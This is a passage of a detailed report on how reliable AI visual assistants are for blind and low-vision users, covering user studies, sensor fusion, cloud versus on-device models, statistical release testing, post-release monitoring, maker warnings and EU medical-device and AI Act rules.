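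Refusals create a new risk of repeated failed attempts. A user who retakes a picture under the same lamp will probably get the same glare and another refusal. After two refusals, the app should suggest something other than retaking the picture the same way.

### Showing several possible answers

When descriptions of the same picture disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong or incomplete. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested whether blind users could use such disagreements to find errors. Fifteen participants, all totally blind or with light perception only, heard descriptions of nine difficult pictures, six of them from VizWiz. For each picture, they received a single description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude), or a merged version that pointed out agreements and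 disagreements. They had up to four minutes per picture to report any claims that seemed unreliable.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged version of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims reported | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims reported | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims reported by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Participants reported 4.9 times as many claims with the merged version as with one description, counting reports of opinions and a few irrelevant comments. False alarms also increased, but by a smaller factor. Of the factual claims participants reported, 78% were wrong or unverifiable with one description, compared with 88% with the merged version.

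These figures probably overstate the benefit. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants could report more errors without catching a larger share. They also knew they were looking for errors. With the merged version, about 95% of reports relied on disagreement between descriptions, so a mistake that all three models made would usually have gone unnoticed. One participant rejected a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

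The method is also slow and needs an internet connection. It sends each picture to three companies and uses another cloud model to merge the results. If a phone took 27 seconds per description, as the Galaxy A55 did with Smol-VL-BLV, nine descriptions would take about four minutes. With less computation, a phone could name the two most likely products, such as "pears or peaches", when their probabilities are close, but this needs testing with users.

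### How users want to hear about doubt

Chen and colleagues also asked participants to rank four ways of presenting how much support each detail had. Counts by model, such as "3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini", had the best average rank, 1.9, followed by percentages at 2.1. Having no indicator came third at 2.8, and phrases such as "moderately supported" came last at 3.1. Several people found the phrases ambiguous. However, four of the 15 participants liked having no indicator best because it sounded the most natural.

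The percentages need explaining to users. In one sample description, a table top was "marble (56%)", which meant that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble. A listener could easily mistake this for a 56% chance that the table was marble.

Users also look for signs of doubt in ordinary wording. When users had a single description, tentative language prompted five of the 24 reports. One participant trusted a chart description because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Hedges therefore help only if they appear when the answer is doubtful, and models do not reliably add them. In *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), a study of chart descriptions, the models gave no sign of uncertainty by default. When questioned later, Claude listed points it was unsure about, all of which it had earlier presented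 with great certainty.

Training can make this worse, as the penalty for hedging in Smol-VL-BLV probably did. Ferdous's evidence suggests that an app would do better to base its wording on token probabilities than to prompt the model to rate its own confidence. Many participants in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues preferred neutral, factual language by default. An app could use such language for most answers and add warnings only to those that score below a tested threshold, since users would soon learn to ignore a warning that came with every answer.

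### Adding a second sensor

A depth or ultrasonic sensor can detect an obstacle that a camera misses, but these sensors also make errors. Polished floors and glass, for example, distort the infrared pattern that some depth cameras project to measure distance. The depth camera then reports holes or obstacles that do not exist.

Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, used a robot's color images to help judge which of its depth readings to trust. A network with about 62,000 weights rated each reading from 0 to 1, and the robot ignored those below 0.3. Ignored readings neither added obstacles to the robot's map nor marked space as clear. If more than 40% of the view was unreliable, the robot slowed from 0.5 to 0.15 meters per second. In severe glare, it collided in 14 of 98 trials without this system and in 1 of 105 with it.

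The check took only 16.5 milliseconds per frame, but at the lower speed the robot takes 67 seconds rather than 20 to travel ten meters. A person would also have to hear a warning and choose to slow down. The most useful lesson for visual assistants is to separate "clear" from "unknown", because an obstacle detector that stays silent in both cases gives its user no reason to take more care.

Extra sensors have had mixed results among blind and low-vision people. In the trial by Pittet and colleagues, the NOA vest reduced contacts with obstacles, but the BuzzClip, an ultrasonic sensor that clips onto a cane and vibrates, did not. Participants bumped into obstacles an average of 3.5 times with the BuzzClip and 2.9 times with the cane alone. They walked at 57% of their preferred speed with the BuzzClip, compared with 68% with the cane alone. Six people complained that the BuzzClip's vibrations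 were too weak, and five that they came too often. Some also found NOA's sounds too frequent or too loud.

Too many warnings can cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to them. Zandi and colleagues cite evidence that too much information can measurably impair navigation, partly because blind travelers need their hearing for traffic and echoes. A second sensor that doubles the number of alerts could therefore make a walk less safe, even if every alert is correct.

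A second sensor is most useful when it fails under different conditions from the first. *Saranga* (2026) demonstrates ultrasonic sensing on palm-sized drones at 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon and a light level at which camera-based systems often fail completely. But cylindrical obstacles returned weaker echoes, so a lamppost might be harder to detect than a wall.

*Multi-Point Laser Detection Device for Ground Hazards in Blind Mobility* reports that in early tests, a cane-mounted ground sensor disoriented testers by giving the same signal for a wall, which requires a large detour, as for a low obstacle, which requires only a small one. The designers added a horizontal laser with a continuous vibration and kept pulsed vibrations for ground hazards. This resolved the ambiguity but gave users more signals to learn.

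### Sending the picture to a cloud model

A cloud model can be much more accurate than one on a phone, but it takes longer to reply. In *Audo-Sight*, Bradshaw, Riahi Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the wait by using both. When a question sounds urgent, their system sends it to both a local model with 4 billion weights and GPT-5. It starts reading the local answer aloud, and when the cloud answer arrives, another language model continues the sentence and corrects any mistakes.

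For urgent questions, the first words were ready about 80% sooner than from GPT-5 alone. This was partly because small specialized programs for text, faces and objects handled about half of the test questions. The local computer was a desktop with a powerful graphics card, so a phone would save less time or none.

The local and cloud answers contradicted each other in 27% of the pairs compared. For these pairs, the system scored 68 out of 100 for handling the contradiction, while simply reading the cloud answer after the local one scored 67. The system was much better at avoiding repetition than at correcting errors. A user in a hurry may act on the first few words before any correction arrives.

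Eight legally blind people tried the system by typing questions about prepared pictures. They preferred its guidance in 62% of responses and GPT-5's in 15%, often because the system was faster. Several said they would accept early mistakes in exchange for speed, but none of them faced a real hazard during the test. Bradshaw and colleagues scored accuracy by comparing answers with GPT-5's, so the scores cannot show when GPT-5 was wrong.

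In *InSight*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a navigation app that falls back from the server to the phone. The phone's detector recognizes 80 kinds of object at 33 frames per second. The server can look for anything the user names, including bollards and construction barriers, and corrects GPS position errors, but it returns only about one frame every three seconds. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers about 4 meters in that time.

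Twenty-one people with visual impairments, three of them blind by the study's definition, walked unfamiliar routes about 300 meters long. With the server mode, 86% stopped within 5 meters of their destination. Both modes did better than Apple Maps. The researchers tested each condition in only one area, so differences between the routes could explain part of the result, although the routes had the same length and number of turns.

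If the connection drops, InSight switches to the phone automatically. The voice and format of the announcements stay the same, but the app can no longer recognize bollards. A user unaware of the switch could take silence to mean there are no bollards ahead. The study did not interrupt the connection to test whether users noticed the switch. A spoken notice at each switch would be simple to add.

Connections sometimes fail in ordinary use. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), 12 of 60 diary entries lacked a completed survey because either the participant closed the app early or the connection timed out. Sending pictures to a server also puts privacy at risk. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues point out that users who cannot see the camera's view may send a bank statement, a medical record or a picture of a bystander without realizing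 it. Automatic fallback makes this harder to control, because it sends the pictures that the phone's model interprets least reliably, and the phone may not be able to tell whether they contain anything private. InSight therefore uses its server only if the user turns that mode on. Some of the people Zheng and colleagues surveyed beforehand accepted server processing for better results, while others wanted everything to stay on the phone.

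### Calling a person

A sighted person can ask what the user is trying to do and change the instructions as the camera moves. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) studied how visually impaired people use Be My AI and found that the app often gave broad descriptions that didn't focus on the user's goal, while human assistants adapted to what the user was doing. One participant in the 2025 diary study said that human descriptions were more accurate "99% of the time", though this was the participant's impression and was not measured.

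The product test by Garg and colleagues would overstate how much asking a person helps, because they kept only photographs in which sighted people could identify the product.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much a call to a sighted person improves accuracy or how long users wait for it. A wait of nearly two minutes, as in the original VizWiz app, is acceptable for reading a letter but not for crossing a street. A call also needs a connection and shows the user's surroundings to another person. Before Zheng and colleagues built InSight, five people rated 15 possible features, and video calls to a sighted assistant were one of the two rated lowest. The sample was tiny, and the question concerned help on unfamiliar routes, where a traveler may need guidance for the whole journey. Someone who only wants to confirm the name of a medicine might rate a call much higher.

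### Training and calibration data for rare cases

Developers can also try to prevent failures by adding rare cases to the training data. The clearest result for blind and low-vision users is still the experiment in which Llama 3.2 learned to transcribe braille. It shows that training can fix a known weakness, but it does not show whether the model's confidence becomes more reliable on unusual objects still missing from the training data.

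Training can also improve the detection of failures. To teach his network which depth readings to distrust, Tsai combined five successive frames, aligned with the help of a separate laser sensor, into a reference distance for each point. He then gave every reading a target score:

reliability = exp(−error/σ)

Here σ is the depth camera's normal error at that distance. At 2 meters it is about 1.8 centimeters, so a reading off by 1 centimeter scores 0.58 and one off by 10 centimeters scores 0.004. The robot needs the laser only to create these training examples. The maker of a phone app could similarly photograph the same package with and without glare, then train a small network to recognize when the glare makes the main model answer wrongly.

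Another option, which takes less work, is to change the sample pictures that engineers use when they quantize a model. Bouguerra and colleagues used 1,000 captioned pictures from one of three web collections. Accuracy fell by about 6.5% whichever collection they used, but the model's confidence matched its accuracy significantly better with a carefully selected collection than with noisier ones.

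None of the three collections was designed to represent rare objects or blind people's photographs, so it is unknown whether adding pictures of white canes, braille displays and blurred labels would help. Unusual pictures can also produce outliers, and widening the range to include them would reduce precision on ordinary pictures.

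## How reliability can be shown before release and checked in use

Confidence thresholds, retakes and better training data can reduce wrong answers, but a maker still has to find out how many remain. Assurance is the evidence and procedures a maker uses to show that a product is safe enough to use. It is difficult for visual assistants because dangerous scenes are rare in ordinary test sets, and if pictures stay on the phone for privacy, the maker can't see which ones led to wrong answers. The evidence in this section comes from statistics, tests of compressed image classifiers, and makers' documents. The classifier tests cover compression and altered pictures, but not photographs taken by blind people. The makers' documents describe products available to blind and low-vision users, but don't include error rates for compressed models or rare inputs.

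### What the cloud provider and the phone maker control

| | Cloud service | On-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in use | Few, chosen by the provider | Many combinations of model, app and system version |
| Computing hardware | Servers the provider knows | Many phones and chips |
| Record of failures | Provider can log pictures and answers if its privacy terms allow | Maker may receive no pictures |
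| Correcting a fault | One change reaches everyone | The change reaches users who install the update |
| Withdrawing a model | Immediate | A phone that stays offline keeps running it |
| Stability | Answers can change overnight | The model stays fixed until an update |
| No connection | Service stops | Model keeps working |

The table leaves out cameras because on-device and cloud models both receive pictures from the same wide range of phones. A cloud provider therefore avoids differences between chips, but not between lenses and image processors.

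An app can run on a very wide range of phones. Google supports Lookout on every Android version since 6.0, which was released in 2015. Users of one product may also have different software because of what they paid. According to Envision's glasses guide (2025), owners of the two cheaper editions get new features and significant enhancements free in the year of purchase and the year after, then pay $199 a year for them. Bug fixes and maintenance updates stay free. A more accurate recognition model could count as either a significant enhancement or a maintenance update, so two people with the same glasses might hear different answers.

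A fixed model also has advantages for the user. Someone who has learned that an app confuses two brands of soup can keep using that knowledge, and the results of a release test still describe the model a year later. A cloud provider can correct the confusion for everyone in an afternoon but can introduce a new one just as quickly.

Some products combine on-device and server models. TalkBack, Android's screen reader, first describes an image with Gemini Nano, a model on the phone. If the user asks for more detail, TalkBack sends the image to a larger model on a server (Android Developers Blog, 2024). Users can tell which model answered because they request the second description themselves. The maker has to test both models and check how often the second description contradicts the first.

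### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a model describes 300 staircases and misses none. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, and statisticians put a limit on it by asking which rates would make such a clean result unlikely. The formula for failure-free walks, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of no misses in n independent trials when the true miss rate is p. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

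(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 operations. For the staircases, the rule gives a limit of 1%. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 trials without a miss, and 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000. With only 14 walks, the size of the Mobilio trial, the exact formula gives a limit of about 19% even if there are no misses.

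A maker that wants to allow for one miss needs a larger test. One miss in n trials gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 4.7/n, so one miss in 30,000 trials shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with one miss, the maker would need about 47,000 trials.

The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand video frames could come from 100 staircases filmed for 300 frames each. If the model misses a staircase because of its patterned carpet, it will probably miss that staircase in most of the frames, so the evidence is closer to 100 trials, with a limit of 3%. Running the same pictures on ten phones doesn't add independent trials either, although it can reveal faults in particular phones.

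Smol-VL-BLV takes 27 seconds to describe a picture on a mid-range phone, so one phone could process 30,000 pictures in a little over nine days. Finding and photographing 30,000 different staircases would take far longer.

Exposing a bad model takes far fewer pictures than showing that a good one is safe. A model that misses one step in three has less than a 2% chance of getting through ten pictures of steps without a miss. If it misses one in twenty, 60 pictures will reveal at least one miss about 95% of the time. A small company can afford a test of that size for every hazard it can think of.

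*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining 3/n limits compounds their pessimism, so a maker who adds them together gets a misleading total. Suppose a model has no misses in 3,000 trials of each of ten hazards. Each hazard has a limit of 1 in 1,000, so adding the ten limits suggests that a walk past all ten could go wrong as often as 1 time in 100. But if the combined risk were that high, the 30,000 trials would have produced about 30 misses. Applying the 3/n calculation to the whole walk gives a limit of 1 in 1,000.

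### A hazard in one picture in a thousand

A hazard can disappear in an average long before the question of 30,000 trials arises. If a share f of the test pictures shows the hazard, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − f) · accuracy on other pictures + f · accuracy on the hazard

The figures below are invented. They describe three versions of a model on a test set where one picture in 1,000 shows a step down.

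| Version | Other pictures | Steps down | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| First compressed version | 95.0% | 0% | 94.9% |
| Second compressed version | 95.3% | 0% | 95.2% |

The first compressed version misses every step but loses only a tenth of a point overall, as a network would if it stopped recognizing one ImageNet class. The second also misses every step, yet it has the best overall score because it does slightly better on everything else. In a test of 10,000 pictures, chance alone can move an average of 95% by about 0.4 points in either direction, so nobody looking at the last column would suspect a problem. That test would include only about ten steps. Collecting 30,000 steps would take 30 million random pictures, so hazards need their own test set.

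### A release test for a compressed model

The natural baseline for a compressed model is its own original, on the same pictures. The maker counts the answers that changed from right to wrong, b, and those that changed from wrong to right, c. If compression were equally likely to do either, the two counts should be similar, and a standard test measures how far apart they are:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

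In Rehman and Shafique's experiment with Idefics3, 4-bit compression turned 257 right answers wrong and 145 wrong answers right. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a value of 31. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

A compressed model can agree with the original model and still be wrong, because the original may be wrong and a distilled model may have learned its teacher's mistakes. People therefore need to establish the right answer for each picture and, for labels, judge whether the model gave the right brand, variety and dose.

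The maker should then report results for each hazard separately in each kind of light. With eight hazards, such as steps, curbs, glass doors and overhanging branches, four lighting conditions and 300 pictures for each combination, the set would contain 9,600 pictures. If the model missed no hazards in a combination, the upper limit on its miss rate there would be 1%. The set should also include similar scenes without the hazard, or a model that always announced a step would pass. Blind and low-vision people should take many of the pictures.

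Gaps in what a system can recognize are easier to find when it has a fixed list of objects. Envision publishes the 89 objects that the Explore feature on its glasses can recognize. The list includes stairs and traffic lights but not curbs, bollards or holes, so a tester or a user can see some of the gaps in advance. A generative model has no such list, so testers have to decide for themselves what inputs it might receive.

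An automated search can supplement the fixed set. The image-altering search by Tian and colleagues found a disagreement between a compressed classifier and its original from every starting picture, using about 25 queries and half a second on average. An earlier method needed more than 3,600 queries. At 27 seconds per answer, 25 queries would take a phone 11 minutes and 3,600 would take more than a day. The search needs only the final labels and probabilities, so it suits phone software that hides intermediate values.

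Tian's team also used the altered pictures it found to train a small add-on that corrected up to 48% of the disagreements. Both the search and the add-on would need changes for a model that writes sentences, because "a step ahead" and "stairs going down" may or may not count as the same answer. The pictures show where two models differ, but not how often a user would take such a picture.

The finished model then has to be tested on each supported chip, because different phones can calculate different values from the same file. Testing every phone is impractical for an app like Lookout, so a developer can group phones by chip and system version, run the full test set on at least one phone from each group, and offer the feature only on groups it has tested.

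System updates are a reason to repeat the test, even if the app has not changed. Spinelli's *Gemma 4 on Arm* describes how the chip designer Arm supplies faster arithmetic through shared software libraries, with no changes to an app's code or model. A faster routine may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The effect is usually tiny, but it could change the model's answer when two options score almost equally, and a faulty routine could cause much larger errors. Makers can run the test on early versions of a system before its public release. They can also release their own updates to a small share of users first, which helps to catch crashes but does little to reveal wrong descriptions.

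Public evidence of such testing is scarce. Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) makes the strongest general claim, that a clinical evaluation has shown the app to be safe and effective when used as intended. The manual gives no error rates, lighting conditions or number of participants, so a reader cannot tell whether the evaluation included blurred medicine labels or dark stairwells.

### Monitoring without collecting pictures

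After release, a cloud provider can ask people to check a sample of its logged pictures and answers. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), for example, allow the company to use submitted pictures to improve its services. But a random sample will contain few rare hazards. If one picture in 1,000 shows a step, a team that checks 1,000 random pictures a week will see about one. The team would find more by using a different model from the one under test to search the logs for pictures likely to contain steps, because the two models are less likely to miss the same steps.

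The maker of an on-device app can still collect some information while users' pictures, such as those of their post or medicine, stay on their phones. The simplest is the result of a self-test on a stored picture, sent with the phone's chip and system version. If the test starts to fail on one type of phone after an update, the maker knows which users to warn. The app could also count crashes, refusals and retakes. A sudden rise in retakes might mean that the model has got worse, but it might also mean that users are taking pictures in poorer light as the evenings get darker.

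Even a count can be sensitive, so some systems add random noise before it leaves the device. In one version, each phone has a question to answer, such as whether the app crashed this week. Half the time it reports the truth, and otherwise it reports a random yes or no. No single report reveals much about its owner, but the maker can estimate the true share t from the share of yes reports, y:

y = 0.5t + 0.25, so t = 2y − 0.5

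If 26% of phones report yes, the estimate is 2%. With 100,000 phones, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. With 1,000 phones it is more than five points, which makes the estimate almost useless to a small developer. A failure that affects one phone in 10,000 would be too rare to detect in either case.

A counter can't record an error that the phone doesn't detect and the user doesn't notice. A "that was wrong" button that sends the picture, with the user's consent, would collect valuable examples, but only of the mistakes people catch. In Hong and Kacorri's test, people caught about half. A maker could instead recruit BLV volunteers who agree to share some of their ordinary pictures for a few weeks, and have sighted people check all the answers, including those nobody questioned. The diary studies with cloud models used much the same method.

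### Envision's release of Gemma 4

In April 2026, Envision announced an offline scene description feature built on Gemma 4, a family of Google models to which it had early access. It worked with Google and Arm on the feature. Envision described the model as "now integrated" into the app's scene description feature, but Spinelli, an Arm executive, called the same work a prototype that Envision had evaluated. The two descriptions may refer to different stages, but they leave it unclear how much testing took place between the prototype and the release.

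The published measurements concern speed. In Arm's early tests of E2B, the smaller phone version of Gemma 4, new processor instructions made the model process input 5.5 times faster on average and write up to 1.6 times faster. The tests included software patches that Arm had not yet released. Neither company reported how long a user waits for a description. If the same gains applied to Smol-VL-BLV, whose 27-second delay came mostly from processing input, it would still take about 6 seconds, so even a large speedup can leave a model too slow for someone who is walking.

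As evidence of accuracy, Envision offered a video in which the app reads text from a display offline. The video shows that the feature can work, but the announcement gives no error rate, no comparison with the earlier cloud version and no results for blurred pictures, dim light or rare objects. It also does not list the supported phones or specify which version of Gemma 4 the app uses. The Decoder reports that the two phone versions take up about 1.3 and 2.5 gigabytes when quantized, so the choice could affect accuracy and the number of phones that can run the model.

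Speed, privacy and offline use don't make a description more likely to be right, though Envision cites them in promoting the feature as more dependable and "more trustworthy". An app that still answers without a connection can be riskier than one that stops working, if its offline answers are worse than its online ones but sound the same.

Envision is well placed to fill this gap because it has offered scene description through the cloud for years. It could run its offline and cloud versions on the same pictures, with the owners' consent, and publish how often each was wrong about text, objects and hazards. Envision may have run such tests already, but without published results, a buyer can compare the offline answers with the cloud ones only by trying them.

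### What makers warn against

Makers publish more about when not to trust an assistant than about how often it is wrong. The table compares three sets of instructions.

| Maker | Movement and danger | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, VoiceOver and Magnifier | Not for navigation, high-risk situations or wherever someone could be hurt | Not for diagnosing or treating any medical condition |
| Microsoft, Seeing AI | Not where the user could be hurt; not as the main or only source of information about surroundings | Not for managing or treating any condition |
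| Be My Eyes, Be My AI | Not for crossing streets or replacing a cane or guide dog | Not for identifying medicines, reading doses or checking for allergens |

Be My Eyes has the most specific warning, and a user can easily tell whether a planned use is on its list. It also urges users to have a person check any answer that matters. The warnings from Apple and Microsoft are less clear about uses such as reading the name on a box of tablets, which is not quite treatment, although a mistake could lead to the wrong treatment. Apple put its warning in a footnote to the press release that introduced the new descriptions, and Envision's announcement of its offline feature has no safety warning.

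On-device and cloud products carry similar warnings, so the warnings are little help in choosing between them. EyeGuide's *Disclaimer*, for a smaller obstacle-detection app, does mention a problem specific to phones. It tells users that the app depends on sensors whose accuracy varies by device, and that it may not detect every obstacle.

Microsoft also makes users responsible for assessing the conditions in which they use Seeing AI and the risk of harm. A sighted person could check the light and the background by looking, but a blind user may not know that a lamp is reflecting off a label. Even a user who did know could not judge the risk without published error rates for glare. These warnings would be more useful if they came with release test results.

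Many people use the products in ways their makers warn against, as the survey by Garg and colleagues found for medication labels. Digital Watch's *AI smart glasses give blind users new independence* mentions a woman who uses Meta's glasses to confirm traffic signals before she crosses the road. The charity Blind Veterans UK tells people never to rely on smart glasses for crossing a road or judging a moving hazard. Kelley, a vision rehabilitation therapist who reviewed the Meta glasses for the American Foundation for the Blind, reached a similar conclusion. When he asked about a lamp, the assistant said it was next to the bed, then several feet away, then slightly to the left, but it was to the right.

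Some new products are designed for use while moving. Google's *Running Guide agent* gives blind runners "STOP" alerts and steering sounds without a cellular connection. It also uses Gemma 4 on the device to interpret the scene, but only on selected frames, such as those with a sudden change of terrain. Selecting frames saves time but adds another possible failure, because the model cannot describe a pothole if the frame that shows it is skipped. A release test would have to cover the selection step as well as the model. A general warning against using such a product for navigation would contradict its purpose, so evidence about missed hazards matters even more.

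### Why a lack of reported harm shows little

Public records contain few reports of harm from visual assistants. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, listed a single incident under "Blind people". It concerns tools that are supposed to make websites accessible, not cameras that describe surroundings, and its only source is a *Financial Times* investigation. Regulators collect reports about medical devices separately, and the database doesn't show what those records contain. Microsoft, for example, asks Seeing AI users in the European Union to report serious incidents to the company and to their national authority.

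An injury appears in a public collection only if the user realizes that the description was wrong, connects it to the injury and tells someone, and a journalist or researcher then writes about it. Suppose 100 people were hurt in a year, half realized that the app was to blame, one in ten of those reported it, and one in twenty of the reports reached the press. The expected number of published cases would be 0.25, with a 78% chance of none. These figures are invented, but the result hardly depends on them, because the product of several small shares is close to zero.

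A user who trips on a step may not suspect that the phone's description was wrong, and if the phone saved neither the picture nor the description, no one can check. A cloud provider might still have both. On-device products could therefore have fewer documented failures than cloud services even if they failed more often. Letting users keep the last few pictures and descriptions on their own phones, along with the model and system version, would partly address this. Users could decide after an accident whether to share them.

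Asking users directly has already uncovered cases missing from the database's listing for blind people, such as the apparent mistake with tablets in the survey by Garg and colleagues. The survey is too small to give a rate of harm, but it suggests that researchers would learn more by asking users regularly than by waiting for reports.

Failures also have to be rarer when a model has more users. Nieberg (2026), in *A blind Gulf War veteran calls on Congress to expand access*, reports on a program that offers free Meta glasses to an estimated 130,000 blind veterans in the United States. If each of them asked one safety-related question a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 13 wrong answers a day, or more than 4,700 a year. Most would probably do no harm. A model could pass a test of 30,000 trials without a failure and still have an error rate close to 1 in 10,000.

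## What law and standards require of devices and of cloud services

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to set a maximum error rate for visual assistants. The purpose a maker states for its product mostly determines what the maker must prove, report and pay for, and it hardly matters whether the model runs on a phone or a server. The rules also don't distinguish compressed models from others. Laws and standards describe duties, so they contain no measurements of compression, rare inputs or blind users' results.

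### The maker's stated purpose

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a medical device as a product, including software, that its maker intends for a medical purpose, and lists compensating for a disability as one such purpose. The Luxembourg government's *Medical devices* gives hearing aids, crutches and wheelchairs as examples. Glasses that warn blind people of obstacles fit the definition in the same way.

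Under the regulation, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. Two apps could therefore run the same model on the same phone and describe a staircase identically, yet only one might be a medical device, because its maker presents it as an aid for blind people. The software's location also makes no difference, so Be My Eyes could not take Be My AI outside the definition merely by running it in the cloud.

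A manufacturer cannot define its product's intended purpose through a disclaimer alone, because under the regulation that purpose also depends on the label, the instructions and any promotional material. If a company advertised glasses to help users walk unaccompanied but advised against navigation in its terms of use, the authorities would have to weigh the two conflicting statements.

Similarly, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on software treats a magnifier intended for people with impaired vision as a medical device, but not an app that turns a phone into a magnifying glass for general use.

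### When an outside body checks the product

The European rules sort devices by risk into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. For most class I devices, the maker evaluates the clinical evidence, compiles the technical documents and declares that the product complies. From class IIa upward, a notified body must assess the product or the maker's procedures before the product can be sold. Notified bodies are independent organizations that national authorities appoint.

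The class of an obstacle detector is uncertain. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or therapy, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Most other software is in class I. A warning about a bollard helps the user decide where to step, which is not obviously a decision about therapy, so a maker could argue for class I. But the law firm Gleiss Lutz observes that virtually no medical software ends up in class I under the current wording. The argument for class I would be much weaker for an app intended for reading medicine doses, because users would act on its answers when treating themselves.

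The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (December 2025) would change the medical device rules, including Rule 11. Lawyers disagree about the effect. Baker McKenzie (2025) expected some software to move to a lower class, with no notified body involved. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above.

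A Commission speaker quoted by RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, said the aim was to match the class to clinical risk and avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. Under that principle, visual assistants could be placed in a low or a high class, because the same app may misread a menu, which does little harm, and miss the edge of a railway platform, which could kill someone.

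The proposal is not yet law, and the 2017 rules apply until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. In June 2026, EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* reported that member states supported the proposal's aims but wanted more work on the text. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December.

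### How a device becomes high-risk AI

The class also determines whether the strictest part of the EU's AI Act applies. AI in a medical device is "high-risk" if a notified body has to assess the device and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it.

| Status in the EU | Outside assessment before sale | High-risk through device law |
|---|---|---|
| Not a medical device | None under device law | No |
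| Class I device | Usually none | No |
| Class IIa, IIb or III device | Required | Yes, if the AI is the device or a safety component |

The same glasses, with the same model and the same errors, would be high-risk in class IIa and not in class I.

High-risk status would matter for rare inputs because the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to test them on data that represent the people and settings they are meant for. The systems must also be resilient to errors and faults, and their instructions must state their accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that reduce it. A maker of glasses that detect obstacles would struggle to meet the data requirement using only daylight photographs taken by sighted people. It would also have to publish accuracy figures of the kind that Envision and Microsoft leave out, although the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

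The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, delayed the start of these duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

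The 2026 regulation also redefined "safety component" as a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. AI used only for convenience or user assistance doesn't count unless its failure would be dangerous. Obstacle warnings would therefore count if a missed warning could lead to a fall, even if the maker called them "user assistance". AI in products with radio parts, such as most smart glasses, is also no longer high-risk just because the product needs an outside check for possible radio interference.

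Under a transitional rule, a maker that sells even one unit of a product before 2 August 2028 can keep selling it, possibly for years, without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to keep an old AI model in the product, even if a newer one would miss fewer steps. The regulation does not specify whether replacing 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones is a significant change. Ferdous's experiment suggests that it can be, because the replacement weakened a model's confidence signal much more than its accuracy.

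Small companies often build on another company's model, such as Gemma or the one built into the iPhone. The maker of a high-risk product and its model supplier will need a written agreement on the information and technical access the maker requires. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". The provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in advance.

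Medical devices could still be exempted from most of these rules. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move them to a separate list in the AI Act, according to Medical Device Network, but the final regulation moved only machinery. The Commission's device proposal would also move medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them unless the Commission passed a further act. A maker planning glasses for 2028 therefore cannot yet be sure which rules will apply.

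### Liability for software and updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive. Under both directives, an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it is stored on a device or reached through the cloud.

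The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it and the needs of the group it is intended for. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts also have to consider any failure to prevent it. This is important for obstacle glasses, because if they fail to detect a step, they fail at the task the customer bought them for.

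Foreseeable use could matter more for a general assistant. Many people in the survey by Garg and colleagues relied on AI to read medication labels, so a maker would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee this use. A clear warning would still help the maker, because it affects how much safety users can expect, but a user agreement cannot exclude liability under the directive.

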